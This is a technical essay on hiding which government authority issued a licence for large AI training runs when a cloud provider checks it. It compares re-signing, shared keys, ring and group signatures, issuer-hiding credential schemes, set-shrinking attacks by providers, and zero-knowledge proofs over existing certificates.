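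The agency could also forge licences by signing certificates for companies that no government had approved, and the provider wouldn't know which authority to ask about them. An auditor could check for this by asking each authority how many licences it had in force and comparing the total with the number in the agency's records. The authorities could not forge one another's licences, because the agency checks the original signatures.

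A thief who stole the agency's key could make licences that every provider would accept and the agency would have no record of. Once somebody noticed the theft, the agency would have to send a new public key to every provider and re-sign all the genuine licences, which is manageable if there are only a few dozen holders. The original licences would still be valid, so no authority would have to reopen an application.

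If a thief stole the South Korean authority's key instead, the agency would unknowingly re-sign licences forged with it until South Korea reported the theft. The agency would then have to revoke every certificate based on a South Korean licence it could not confirm. A provider whose customer's certificate was revoked on the day South Korea announced the theft could guess where the licence came from. Ordinary revocations would also take longer to reach providers, because the agency must see the authority's list before updating its own. If both published their lists daily, the delay could be two days instead of one.

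### One key for every authority

In the second approach, the five authorities each hold a copy of the same private key and sign licences under a common name. The provider checks every licence with a single public key. No agency handles the licences, so only the buyer and the authority that approved a licence need to know who issued it. The authorities would have to use the same template, choose serial numbers at random and publish a joint revocation list.

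This hides the issuer better than re-signing does, but it makes forgery easier. Any of the five governments could license a favoured company without a proper review. The other four might find the licence, but the signature would not show which government had issued it, so the culprit could deny it. If each government had a separate key, the signature would be evidence against the one whose key was used.

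Theft is also more likely, because a thief can target the least secure of the five authorities. Suppose each authority has a 2% chance of losing its key in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one loses its key is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. With twenty authorities, it is about 33%.

The theft of a shared key would also do more damage. In the ordinary chain, the theft of South Korea's key affects only South Korean licences. If someone steals a shared key, no provider can tell a genuine licence from a forged one, so all five authorities have to get a new key and reissue every licence. They would have to do the same to expel a member, since the expelled government would still have its copy. And a provider whose own government recognised only four of the five could not refuse licences from the fifth, because it could not identify them.

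Splitting the key would reduce these risks. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* describes credential systems in which each issuer holds a share of one signing key, and a set number of issuers must cooperate to issue a credential. If three of the five authorities had to take part, a thief would need to steal three shares, and no government could forge a licence alone. But the South Korean authority would need two others to help sign each licence, and in a simple version they would learn whose licence it was. If they reviewed the application, South Korea would no longer make its own licensing decisions. If they signed without reviewing it, South Korea could again license anyone it liked. Group signatures, in which each authority has its own secret key but providers need only one public key, avoid some of these problems but require more complicated cryptography.

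Re-signing looks like the better of the two simple remedies for a small scheme. It requires guarding one new key instead of five copies, and the agency's records show which government approved each licence. But a buyer would have to accept that an international agency knew which government had licensed it.

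## What hiding the issuer means, and when it hides anything

Cryptographers define issuer hiding with a guessing game. The provider picks two authorities from its accepted set, say Canada's and South Korea's, and tries to tell which one issued the licence.

1. Both authorities sign the same licence, with the same holder, ceiling, expiry date and conditions.
2. A referee secretly tosses a coin and gives the buyer one of the two signed copies.
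3. The buyer proves to the provider that it holds a licence from one of the two authorities.
4. The provider names the authority.

A provider that ignored the proof and guessed which of two governments issued the licence would be right half the time. The scheme hides the issuer if no provider with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better. Formally, the provider's chance of being right must be at most 1/2 + ε, where ε becomes negligible as the keys get longer. With an ordinary certificate chain, the provider would be right every time, because it could check the signature against both governments' public keys.

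The test needs only two authorities. A provider that could beat chance with ten equally likely authorities must be able to tell at least one pair of them apart, so it would also beat chance in a test with just that pair.

*Hidden Issuer Anonymous Credential* (Bosk, Frey and colleagues, 2022) defines a version of the game in which the provider gets both authorities' private keys and both signed copies, and can request as many proofs as it likes. *Compact Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential* (Sanders and Traoré, 2024) lets the provider create the authorities' keys and sign both copies itself, provided that everything passes the usual validity checks. So even the South Korean authority, using its own records, could not match a proof to the licence it had signed.

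The game makes the issuer harder to identify than it usually is in practice, because it assumes that both authorities have licensed the same company, when normally only one has. If the buyer gives its name, the provider can ask the South Korean authority whether it licensed that company, and cryptography cannot stop the authority from answering. A denial would also help the provider. If the French state owned the provider and told it that France had not licensed the buyer, the provider could narrow five possible issuers to four.

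Another weakness is that the issuer may not stay hidden. Bosk and colleagues rely on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so a provider that kept the proof might be able to identify the issuer years later. Katz and Sefranek (2025), in *Issuer Hiding for BBS-Based Anonymous Credentials*, offer what they call everlasting anonymity, which means that a stored proof would not reveal the issuer even to someone with unlimited computing power. A government that expects its licences to stay sensitive for decades should probably insist on this.

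### Other things a licence check can hide

A check can also hide the buyer's name, prevent the provider from linking two rentals (unlinkability), or let the buyer show some fields of the licence and withhold others (selective disclosure). People often discuss these together with issuer hiding, but a scheme can have one without the rest:

| What the buyer shows | What this hides | What the provider still learns |
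|---|---|---|
| Its name and every field of the licence, with a proof that one of five authorities signed it | The issuer | The buyer, all the terms, and that the same buyer came last month |
| An ordinary certificate that identifies the holder only by a key | The buyer's name | The issuer, all the terms, and that the same key came last month |
| A new nameless certificate for each rental, on terms that South Korea gives every licence holder | Whether two rentals belong to one buyer | The issuer and all the terms |
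| Its name, the issuer and most of the licence, but not a duty to report test results to the authority | The withheld field | Everything else |

The nameless certificates in the third row hide the buyer's name as well as the link between rentals. Unlinkability always requires hiding the name, because a provider could use it to match two rentals.

For the last row, the authority could sign a list of commitments, one for each field, and the buyer would open only the ones it wanted to show. The list and its signature stay the same from one rental to the next, so this doesn't make the rentals unlinkable.

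Published schemes also differ in what they hide. Conventional anonymous credentials prevent linking and let the holder withhold fields, but they reveal the issuer. Sanders and Traoré point out that the scheme by Bosk and colleagues hides the issuer but requires the holder to reveal every field the issuer certified.

*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* describes another property, blind issuance, which hides information from the issuer instead of the provider. It would have little use here, since an authority can hardly license a training run without reading the application. Its main use would be to hide the buyer's private key, which the authority has no reason to see.

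Most of this research aims to protect the holder's identity. Flamini, Friedrichs and colleagues (2026), in *Issuer-Hiding Anonymous Tokens and Credentials from Key-Randomizable Signatures*, object to revealing the issuer partly because it narrows down who the holder might be. A cloud provider has usually identified its buyer already, so the buyer has little anonymity to protect, and the remaining secret is the issuer's name.

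### What the provider already knows

Suppose the provider accepts licences from ten authorities. Given the buyer's place of incorporation, South Korea's authority is 95% likely to be the issuer, and each of the other nine is about 0.56% likely. The buyer then sends a perfect issuer-hiding proof.

The provider has no reason to change any of these figures. Every authority's licence would have produced a proof that looked the same, so seeing the proof is no more likely under one issuer than under another. By Bayes' rule, the provider multiplies its old odds by the ratio of those likelihoods:

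(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × 1 = 19.

The odds that South Korea signed the licence were 19 to 1 before the check, and they are the same after it. The proof adds no information about which of the ten governments signed, but it can't remove information the provider already had.

One can measure how unsure the provider is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula multiplies each authority's probability p by log₂(1/p) and adds up the results. If all ten authorities were equally likely, the uncertainty would be

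log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits.

With South Korea at 95%, it is

0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂ 180 ≈ 0.07 + 0.37 = 0.44 bits.

(The 180 comes from the nine unlikely authorities, each with a probability of 0.05/9, or 1/180.) The uncertainty is about the same as with 1.4 equally likely authorities.

An ordinary certificate would remove the provider's 0.44 bits of uncertainty by naming the issuer, so issuer hiding withholds that much on average. Most of this protection goes to buyers with licences from unexpected countries. If South Korea issued the licence, naming it would reveal only 0.07 bits, because the provider already thought it was the likely issuer. If one of the other nine authorities issued it, naming that authority would reveal about 7.5 bits. Hiding the issuer in that case leaves the provider wrongly believing that the licence probably came from South Korea.

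The proof reveals that the issuer is in the accepted set, which the provider would usually have assumed anyway. But if the buyer came from a country outside that set, the provider would learn that some other government had licensed it.

### Who could have issued the licence

For many companies the figure would be higher than 95%. If the law required South Korean developers to apply to their own authority, the provider might be 99.9% sure who had licensed a wholly South Korean company, leaving about 0.015 bits of uncertainty. The scheme would still pass the guessing game even though the issuer would be obvious.

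Issuer hiding would leave such a company's government one small advantage. With an ordinary licence, the provider has a document with South Korea's signature on it, which it could show to a journalist or a court. With a hidden issuer it can only say what it assumes. Kaaniche, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Issuer Hiding for BBS-based Anonymous Credentials*, see this deniability as a danger, because an authority that knowingly certified something false could use it too. (A later section discusses whether providers should be kept from knowing the issuer at all.)

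Hiding the issuer conceals more when the developer is a multinational. Suppose a developer has its headquarters in Canada and research subsidiaries in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, any of which could have applied for the licence. If the provider assigns a 40% probability to Canada and 20% to each of the others, its uncertainty is 1.92 bits, close to the 2 bits it would have if all four were equally likely. This uncertainty depends on the developer being able to choose its regulator. If the governments agreed that the parent company's home authority must issue the licence, the provider would know that Canada issued it. The provider can also see which subsidiary signed the rental contract, and might raise its estimate for that country.

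Issuer hiding can also be useful when the country is obvious. Suppose France's civil regulator and its defence ministry both issue licences, each with its own key, and one French licence in ten comes from the ministry. A provider that knows its buyer is French has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which one issued the licence. That is hardly more than in the 95% example, but bits don't measure how sensitive a secret is, and this one is much more sensitive because the ministry's name would reveal a military project.

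If the buyer is a missile manufacturer, the provider will guess the issuer. France could also get much the same protection with less cryptography by having both bodies sign with one national key. Sharing a key is risky among governments that don't trust one another, but less so within a single government.

The length of the list of accepted issuers can overstate how well it hides the one that issued a licence. If the list has ten authorities but only two have ever issued a licence, the uncertainty about the issuer is at most one bit. If one of those two issued nine of the ten licences in existence, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. Bosk and colleagues warn that a list can fail to hide the issuer if it is too short or includes issuers that don't issue that type of credential. Sanders and Traoré give the example of adding a university to a list of bodies that issue driving licences. They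 say that issuer hiding is meaningful only if at least two issuers on the list are authorised to certify what the holder shows.

A new licensing scheme would probably start out in this position, because it would have only a few licence holders. The first buyer couldn't hide its licence's issuer from the provider if everyone knew that only one authority had opened for applications.

Unusual licence terms would reveal the issuer here, just as they would with a re-signing agency. The guessing game doesn't test for this because both authorities in it sign the same licence. If only two of ten equally likely authorities require a particular security standard, a buyer that shows this condition reduces the provider's uncertainty from 3.32 bits to 1 bit. If only one authority requires it, the uncertainty falls to zero.

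Selective disclosure helps with terms that the provider does not need to see in full. The buyer could prove that its licence lasts until the end of the rental without showing the expiry date. But the provider has to see any condition that it must enforce, so the authorities would still need a standard list of such conditions. Bosk and colleagues add that issuers must agree on a template for credentials and on the mathematical parameters behind their keys.

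### A provider that changes the list

A dishonest provider could try to identify the issuer by changing the accepted set. Bosk and colleagues describe a verifier that recognises a returning user by other means and removes one more issuer from the set at each visit. When the user can no longer produce a proof, the last issuer removed must be the user's.

During a long training run, the provider has to keep checking that the licence is still in force, and it can use these checks to work out which authority issued the licence. Weekly checks over 96 days would be enough to eliminate ten authorities one by one. If the provider instead halved the list of remaining authorities each time, it would need at most four checks.

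To prevent this, Bosk and colleagues suggest that the user's software remember the lists it has seen from each verifier, and stop when too few issuers appear on all of them. Governments could deal with the problem more simply by fixing the set of accepted issuers in law, so a provider has no excuse for showing a buyer a shorter list.

In several schemes the provider also publishes cryptographic data alongside the list, and badly formed data could leak the issuer. Sanders and Traoré's scheme lets anyone audit this data. They suggest that each user's device could run the audit with a low probability, since somebody would almost certainly catch a cheating provider. That works for a national identity scheme with millions of users, but with 30 licence checks and a 1% chance of an audit each time, the probability of catching the provider is only 26%. Buyers of compute should run the audit every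 time, which would cost very little compared with 30,000 chips. *Constant-Size Issuer Hiding for BBS Credentials via Randomizable Keys* (Flamini, Friedrichs and Lehmann, 2026) avoids secret keys that are specific to each verifier, partly because managing them affects how much privacy users get in practice.

### Dummy issuers

If the accepted set is too small to hide the issuer, one option is to add fake authorities to it. *Differential Trust* proposes something like this for credentials that several authorities issue together. Each authority has a weight, and the holder must show that the weights of the credential's issuers add up to at least some threshold. The total can reveal the issuers. If three authorities have weights of 1, 2 and 4, a total of 5 can only come from those with weights 1 and 4.

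The paper suggests adding dummy issuers with a weight of zero, which holders would include at random in their proofs. With 50 real issuers and 100 dummies, every combination of real issuers could appear with any of 2^100 selections of dummies. The proposal assumes the verifier can't tell the dummies from the real issuers.

That enormous number overstates how well the issuers are hidden if the verifier knows the real authorities' weights. A total of 5 still has to come from the authorities with weights 1 and 4, whichever dummies the holder adds. The paper's other suggestion, to prove only that the total reaches the threshold, seems better because three different combinations of the real authorities reach at least 5.

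A training-compute licence in the running example has one issuer and no weights. Padding the accepted set would mean adding keys that belong to no working authority. A provider could probably identify these dummies in an afternoon, because real licensing authorities are public bodies with a legal basis, an address and staff. Adding 90 dummies to ten real authorities therefore wouldn't raise the provider's uncertainty from 3.32 bits to the 6.64 bits it would have if it considered all 100 equally likely.

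Adding dummy keys wouldn't make it harder for the provider to guess which government licensed the buyer, because a dummy key doesn't add another government to the possibilities. This is true even if the governments publish the keys without saying whose they are and the provider can't tell which are dummies. If the buyer's place of incorporation made South Korea 95% likely before the dummy keys were added, it would still be 95% likely afterwards. Dummy keys also create a risk of forgery, because anyone who kept the private half of one could sign licences that every provider would accept.

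Padding is more likely to work if the added authorities are real but idle. If ten governments each had a working regulator and none disclosed how many licences it had issued, a provider might not realise that only two were active. But the governments would have to keep even basic statistics from their own public, which is hard to justify for so little uncertainty.

### When hiding the issuer protects something

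Hiding the issuer protects a real secret when all of the following hold:

- At least two authorities could plausibly have licensed this particular buyer, given everything the provider knows about its owners, location and business.
- As far as the provider can tell, more than one of them is actually issuing licences of this kind.
- Whatever the buyer has to show looks the same whichever authority signed the licence.
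- The provider can't shorten the accepted set to test one buyer.
- The authorities don't tell the provider whom they have licensed. A public register of licence holders would defeat the whole scheme if it named the issuer.
- Somebody has a reason to mind if the provider learns the answer.

A multinational with a real choice of regulator could meet all of these conditions, as could a French defence project run by a company that also does civil work. The South Korean buyer in the running example probably fails the first condition.

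## Credentials that prove one of several issuers signed

Cryptographers can hide which authority issued a licence in two ways. In older designs, the authority hides its identity when it signs the licence. In newer ones, the authority signs under its own key, and the buyer hides that key each time they show the licence to a provider.

### Ring signatures

A ring signature shows that the holder of one of several private keys signed a document, but not which one. The signer uses its own private key and the other holders' public keys. The others don't have to take part or even know about it.

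The method builds on the zero-knowledge proof in the first section, which used the secret 8 and the public number 3. Anyone could have faked a record of that proof by choosing the challenge and the answer first. A ring signature combines one real proof with a faked one for every other key.

Suppose South Korea's licensing authority has private key 8 and public key 3, and Canada's has public key 13. South Korea's authority wants to sign a licence with a signature that could have come from either of them. All remainders below are from division by 23.

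1. It fakes a proof for Canada's key. It picks a challenge of 4 and an answer of 9, and works out that the starting number must be 8, because 8 × 13^4 and 2^9 both leave 6.
2. It begins a real proof for its own key. It picks the random number 5, and 2^5 leaves 9, which is the second starting number.
3. It hashes the licence together with the 8 and the 9. Suppose the result is 7. The two challenges must add up to this number.
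4. Canada's challenge is 4, so its own must be 3. Its answer is 5 + 3 × 8 = 29, which it reduces to 7 by subtracting 22.
5. The provider recomputes the hash and checks that 4 + 3 = 7. It then checks both proofs: 8 × 13^4 and 2^9 both leave 6, and 9 × 3^3 and 2^7 both leave 13.

South Korea could not have faked both proofs, because it had to fix both starting numbers before it knew the sum of the challenges. The provider sees two valid proofs and can't tell which is fake.

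To use ring signatures, licensing authorities would only have to publish public keys of the same type. They would need no common body or shared secret. But Canada might object to appearing as a possible signer of licences it would have refused, and it couldn't stop South Korea from using Canada's public key.

A bigger problem is that the authority fixes the list of possible signers when it signs. A provider whose government recognised only four of five authorities would have to refuse every licence that named all five. And if someone stole South Korea's key, they could forge licences that any of the five might have signed. Even after South Korea replaced its key, all five authorities would have to reissue their licences, because every genuine licence would still name the stolen key.

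Letting the buyer hide which issuer signed is more flexible. In what Sanders and Traoré describe as the simplest version, the buyer disguises its issuer's public key by raising it to a random power, then proves that the disguised key comes from one of the keys on the provider's list. This proof, called an OR-proof, can mix real and fake proofs as a ring signature does. Each provider can have its own list, and the authority doesn't need to know what is on it.

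The proof gets longer as the list grows. In a scheme like the toy version, each authority adds one challenge and one answer, or about 64 bytes with numbers of realistic size. Sixteen authorities would add about 1 kilobyte, and 200 about 13 kilobytes. Sanders and Traoré think this growth can quickly become cumbersome. That is a fair worry for a digital identity system with thousands of issuers, but a licensing regime is unlikely to have more authorities than there are countries.

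### Group signatures

A group signature also hides which member signed, but a designated party, the opener, can identify the signer. In a common design, the signature contains the signer's identity, encrypted so that only the opener can read it. The signer also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted identity is its own, so South Korea cannot sign a licence and encrypt Canada's name in it.

This would require more of the authorities than a ring signature would. They would have to choose a manager to admit members, choose an opener, and agree on when the opener may act. The opener could identify the issuer of any licence it obtained, but unlike the re-signing agency described earlier, it wouldn't need to see a licence unless something went wrong. The authorities could split the opener's key among several governments. They should keep the manager and the opener separate, so that an independent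 opener could discover if a dishonest manager had admitted an authority that doesn't exist.

Kaaniche and colleagues start from credentials in which the buyer hides the issuer's identity, and add an opener, a party that can reveal it. Every proof contains the issuer's public key, encrypted for the opener, and zero-knowledge proofs show that this key signed the licence and is on the provider's list. If a licensed run turned out to be dangerous, the French provider could send its stored proof to the opener, which would decrypt the key and learn that South Korea had approved the run. The scheme is meant to work even if a dishonest authority gives its favoured companies a sealed device that produces valid proofs. Investigators might never find a licence in that case, but each proof would still contain the authority's encrypted key.

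### A list that the provider signs

In 2021 Bobolz and colleagues published a scheme in which the proof stays the same length however long the list is. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* sets it out step by step. Applied to compute licences, it would work as follows:

1. Each authority creates a key pair, and the South Korean authority signs the buyer's licence with its private key.
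2. The provider creates a key pair too. It signs the public key of every authority it accepts and publishes the signatures.
3. The buyer downloads them and picks out the provider's signature on the South Korean key.
4. The buyer proves in zero knowledge that it holds a licence valid under some key, and that the provider signed that key.

The provider's public key, P, is known to both sides, and so is the condition that the licence must meet. The buyer keeps four things secret: the fields of the licence F, the issuer's public key K, the issuer's signature s and the provider's signature t. It proves this statement:

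*I know F, K, s and t such that*

- *F has a ceiling of at least 10^26 FLOP and an expiry date after the end of the rental,*
- *s is a valid signature on F under the key K, and*
- *t is a valid signature on K under the key P.*

The second and third lines must refer to the same K. Otherwise the buyer could combine a licence from an authority that the provider doesn't accept with the provider's signature on South Korea's key. The buyer also includes a session identifier so that nobody can reuse the proof in another session. The original scheme adds a proof that the licence is still in force, which is discussed later with revocation.

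The proof covers one licence and two signatures, whether the provider accepts five authorities or 500. A longer list gives the provider more keys to sign, but it signs them only once for each version of the list. The buyer also has more to download, and it should download the whole list, because requesting only the signature on South Korea's key would reveal the issuer. Based on the sizes Sanders and Traoré report for the scheme's components, a list of 16 authorities would take up about 5 kilobytes.

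*Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* criticises the scheme because all issuers must agree on the same fields, and adding a field means setting up the whole system again. Its own scheme, IRAC, lets each issuer use only some of the fields and fill the remaining places with zeros. South Korea could then introduce a new security condition without making its licences look different from Canada's.

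### A shorter proof

The buyer in the Bobolz scheme has to prove something complicated because the key that verifies the licence is secret. In the 2023 version of *Efficient Issuer-Hiding Authentication, Application to Anonymous Credential*, Sanders and Traoré hide the issuer without any zero-knowledge proof by changing the signature check so that it uses every accepted authority's key in the same way.

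A toy version of the scheme needs only addition and multiplication. In the real scheme, the secret numbers appear only as exponents, and a function called a pairing lets the provider check the arithmetic without seeing those numbers.

Suppose the private keys are 2 for Canada, 5 for France and 3 for South Korea, and every signature also uses the number 4. The licence has one field, with the value 6. South Korea signs it by computing 4 + 6 × 3 = 22. Normally the provider would check the 22 against South Korea's public key, and so would learn that South Korea issued the licence.

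Instead, the provider uses all three keys and expects

4 + 6 × (2 + 5 + 3) = 64.

The value 64 is too high by 6 × (2 + 5) = 42, the contribution of Canada and France. The buyer therefore sends 42 as a correction, which leaves 64 − 42 = 22.

On its own the correction would reveal the issuer, because a Canadian licence would need 48 and a French one 30. So the buyer adds a random number to the correction and subtracts it from the signature. If the number is 10, the buyer sends 52 and 12, and the provider checks that 64 − 52 = 12. Any of the three authorities could be behind those two numbers:

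| Issuer | Signature | Correction | Random number | What the buyer sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 16 | 48 | 4 | 52 and 12 |
| France | 34 | 30 | 22 | 52 and 12 |
| South Korea | 22 | 42 | 10 | 52 and 12 |

In the real scheme, all the random numbers are equally likely, so even unlimited computing power would not help the provider choose between the rows.

A buyer with no licence could still pass the check by sending a correction of 60, which cancels all three keys and leaves only the common number, 4. The scheme publishes that number in a form that anyone can use as a signature. To prevent this forgery, the provider adds a secret number, say 7, to each key and publishes the results in disguised form. Buyers must build their corrections from these disguised keys. An honest buyer cancels two of the three keys, so the provider expects a correction to contain the 7 twice for each unit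 of the field. A cheat who cancels all three ends up with one 7 too many and can't remove it without knowing the secret number. The provider also needs a second secret number to make sure that buyers use the disguised keys.

This makes the buyer's message much shorter. Sanders and Traoré put it at 224 bytes, compared with 688 for the Bobolz scheme. Both figures exclude the licence's fields, each of which takes up to 32 bytes whether shown or hidden. With 13 fields, the totals would be about 640 and 1,104 bytes, which reduces the saving from about two-thirds to about two-fifths. If the buyer shows every field, a simpler version needs only 192 bytes, and Sanders and Traoré give 960 for the scheme by Bosk and colleagues.

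The provider needs its secret numbers to check a licence, but a provider that knows the 7 can also cancel all three keys itself and make up a valid-looking proof. An inspector who found such a proof in the provider's files could not tell whether a buyer had ever presented a licence. The Bobolz scheme has a similar weakness if the provider signs the list, because the provider could secretly sign a key of its own and issue itself a licence. For a government that wants to audit cloud companies, the risk of forged proofs seems a more serious drawback than a few hundred extra bytes.

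### Hiding the issuer with BBS signatures

Sanders and Traoré's scheme uses Pointcheval–Sanders signatures. Katz and Sefranek use BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, and call them a leading candidate for standardisation. They report interest from Google, Apple and Cloudflare, and say that the EU and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, are evaluating anonymous credentials. Slides by the cryptographer Tessaro list a 2013 ISO standard on anonymous digital signatures as part of the work on standardising BBS.

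A BBS issuer signs by dividing, rather than multiplying as a Pointcheval–Sanders issuer does. Suppose the fields of a licence give the number 10, the issuer's private key is 3 and the issuer picks the random number 2. The signature consists of 10 ÷ (3 + 2) = 2 and the random number. The provider checks that 2 × (3 + 2) = 10. As before, the real scheme hides the private key in an exponent, but the provider needs the matching public key and so learns who the issuer is.

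In a paper released in 2025 and published at the PKC 2026 cryptography conference the following May, Katz and Sefranek show how the holder of a BBS credential can hide which issuer on the verifier's list signed it. They say their construction can be integrated into existing standards. As in Sanders and Traoré's scheme, the proof doesn't grow with the list, and each provider has to create a secret key for its own list.

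Flamini and colleagues' later paper on constant-size proofs removes the secret key by letting the holder multiply the issuer's public key by a random factor and adjust the signature to match. In the toy example, a factor of 4 turns the 3 and the 2 into 12 and 8. The buyer divides the signature by 4 to get 0.5, and 0.5 × (12 + 8) is still 10. The buyer must also prove that the disguised key came from one on the list. Anyone, including an inspector, can check the result.

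A second paper by Flamini, written with Katz, Sefranek and others, also avoids secret keys for the list, but its proofs grow in proportion to the list, or more slowly with more complicated techniques. This growth would hardly matter with 16 licensing authorities, but the constant-size paper describes it as a bottleneck where there are hundreds or thousands of issuers.

The security proofs also make different assumptions. Several use the *generic group model*, which assumes an attacker can combine the scheme's numbers only through its standard operations and can't exploit how a computer represents them. In this model, with the usual choice of numbers, Sanders and Traoré's bound implies that an attacker who performs 2^80 operations has at most about a 1 in 2^94 chance of forging a credential. The *algebraic group model* allows the attacker more freedom, so a proof in it is somewhat more convincing.

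| Scheme | Size without fields | Time for buyer and provider | Secret needed to check? | How well it hides the issuer | Why forgery should be infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobolz and colleagues | 688 bytes | 6 ms and 9 ms | No | As well as its zero-knowledge proof hides secrets | Secure signatures and proofs, honest issuers |
| Sanders and Traoré | 224 bytes | 3.6 ms and 3.6 ms | Yes | Unconditionally, if the list's data is well formed | Generic group model, honest issuers |
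| Katz and Sefranek | Constant | – | Yes | Everlasting | Generic group model |
| Kaaniche and colleagues | – | – | No | Everlasting | Algebraic group model, issuers may be dishonest |

The sizes and times in the first two rows come from Sanders and Traoré. They timed individual operations on a laptop processor and added up the times for a passport with 13 fields, of which the holder shows three. Their scheme loses its advantage when there are many fields. If the holder shows half of them, the Bobolz scheme becomes faster for the holder above 31 fields and for the verifier at about 109. A compute licence might have five or ten fields, which is below both thresholds.

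These times are negligible for a 96-day run, since even weekly checks would take a fraction of a second in total. Designers of a licensing system should care more about whether an inspector can verify the proofs and whether ordinary software supports the signatures. A large quantum computer would break all four schemes because it could work out the private keys and forge licences, even where past issuers stayed hidden.

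The assumption of honest issuers seems odd in a system for governments that may not trust one another. Sanders and Traoré defend it by saying that a dishonest issuer on the list can sign whatever it likes, so nothing could prevent false credentials. Kaaniche and colleagues think the assumption is unrealistic. They describe attacks in which a user works with one authorised issuer to forge credentials with any content. The user can pass as a customer of any trusted issuer, and no one can identify the culprit.

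Both arguments have some merit for compute licences. Any government on the list can already approve an unsafe project, so these attacks may not let more unsafe projects through. But the culprit could deny responsibility, as with a shared key.

### Hiding the middle of a chain

The certificate chain in the earlier example ran from a common body to the South Korean authority and then to the buyer. *Delegatable credentials* let the buyer prove that such a chain exists without showing the links in the middle. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* recommends them where the chain would reveal something about the holder or how the issuer is organised.

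With C as the common body's public key, the buyer would prove: *I know F, K, s and t such that s is a valid signature on F under K, and t is a valid signature on K under C.* This is the Bobolz statement with the common body's key in place of the provider's. The main difference is that delegatable credentials require the provider to accept every authority the common body has certified, whereas Bobolz and colleagues let each provider choose which authorities to accept.

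A chain can also have more links. If the French authority let the defence ministry issue licences under it, the chain would run from the common body to the French authority, then to the ministry and then to the buyer. A delegatable credential could hide both the authority and the ministry.

The proof would have to cover one more signature. If the provider could see the length of the chain and only France used the extra link, the length would identify the ministry. To prevent this, the other authorities could add a dummy link. For example, each could certify a second key of its own and sign all its licences with that key.

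### Singling out one authority in sixteen

All the schemes that let a provider choose its accepted set are open to the attack described in the previous section, in which the provider changes the set between checks. Each check gives the provider one yes-or-no answer, so four checks are enough to distinguish 16 authorities (2^4 = 16).

Rejecting short lists would not protect buyers, because the provider can run the attack with lists that all have eight authorities. It numbers the authorities from 0 to 15 and writes each number as a sum of distinct numbers from 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first list contains the authorities whose sum includes the 8, the second those whose sum includes the 4, and so on. If South Korea is number 11, which is 8 + 2 + 1, it appears on the first, third and fourth lists.

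| Check | Accepted set | Can the buyer produce a proof? | Authorities still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 15 | Yes | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 and 12 to 15 | No | 8 to 11 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15 | Yes | 10 and 11 |
| 4 | All odd numbers | Yes | 11 |

After four checks the provider knows that South Korea issued the licence. The number of checks grows slowly with the number of authorities, so 32 authorities would need five checks and 200 would need eight. A provider with a good guess could use fewer. If it thought South Korea was 95% likely, it could send a list without South Korea and see whether the buyer failed the check.

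The zero-knowledge proofs don't protect the buyer, because each one correctly reveals only that the issuer is on the list. The audit that Sanders and Traoré propose doesn't help either, because all four lists contain genuine keys and well-formed data. The buyer also can't protect itself by refusing only when its issuer is missing, since refusing would tell the provider that the issuer isn't on that list. It would have to refuse any suspicious list, even one that includes its issuer.

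The provider can write the later lists without knowing the earlier answers, so it could divide the attack among several companies. Suppose the buyer asks four providers for quotes, and each uses its own fixed list from the table. The four could pool their results and identify South Korea, even though no list ever changes. The buyer's software would miss this if it only looked for changes in each provider's list. It would need to compare lists across providers.

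### One public set for everyone

The most direct remedy is for governments to agree on one set of accepted issuers, publish it, and require every provider to use it. The buyer's software would hold a copy and refuse to answer a check based on any other set. Every check would then give the same answer, so repeated checks would reveal nothing more about the issuer than the first.

In the schemes with signed lists, someone other than the provider should sign the list. Kaaniche and colleagues make this possible for BBS credentials by letting a trusted certification authority prepare the list's data. The provider could then no longer add a key of its own, which would also make its records more useful to an inspector.

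Adopting a common set of issuers gives governments less control over whose licences they honour. Suppose Japan doesn't trust two of the 16 authorities. If it adopts the common set, its cloud companies must rent chips to buyers licensed by those two, and can't tell which buyers they are. If Japan keeps its own list of 14, a buyer that passes in France but fails in Japan reveals that its licence came from one of the two. A few national exceptions might be tolerable if they were public and rarely changed, because buyers licensed by those two authorities would know not to apply in Japan.

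Even a common set has to change sometimes, and each change works like one round of the attack. If the members expel an authority, its licence holders will fail their next check, and their providers will learn who issued the licences. The members could limit this by changing the set once a year and giving affected buyers time to get a new licence from another authority. They couldn't wait that long if an authority's key were stolen, because the thief could issue licences until providers stopped accepting that key.

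Whoever signs the common list would also become a target, because a thief with the signing key could approve a made-up authority. Neither the published list nor the buyers' proofs would show anything wrong. The governments could reduce this risk by splitting the key among themselves, as with the opener's key.

Letting buyers choose the list would avoid both a common list and lists chosen by providers. *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* takes this approach in IRAC, where producing a proof takes up to a second. The French provider would only have to check that it recognised every authority on the buyer's list. But a buyer who mistakenly used two lists with only South Korea in common would reveal the issuer to any provider that saw both. The buyer's safest choice would be the full list that everyone else used, which in practice would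 again be a common list.

For a few dozen authorities, the simplest arrangement may be to list their public keys in a treaty and have buyers use OR-proofs. The proofs grow with the list, but at this size they would be a few kilobytes long. Providers would have no secret numbers to protect, and nobody would have to sign the list with a key that could be stolen.

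## Zero-knowledge proofs over certificates already in use

Most of the credentials in the previous section would require licensing authorities to adopt a new kind of signature. A buyer can avoid this by making a zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary licence certificate. The buyer keeps the certificate secret, runs the checks the provider would have run, and sends a proof that the certificate passed them all. The authority signs licences as before and doesn't need to know about the proofs.

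In the running example, the French provider would see:

- the public keys of the five accepted authorities, or just the common body's root key
- the buyer's name and public key
- the ceiling and end date that the rental requires
- its own challenge and the buyer's answer.

It would not see the licence or the certificate for the South Korean authority's key.

The provider has to identify the buyer anyway, so the buyer can show its name and key. The buyer signs the challenge as before, and the proof shows that the hidden licence contains the same key.

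### Turning the checks into a circuit

Someone first has to translate the checks into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of equations that use only addition and multiplication. The buyer then fills in the unknown numbers and proves that every equation holds.

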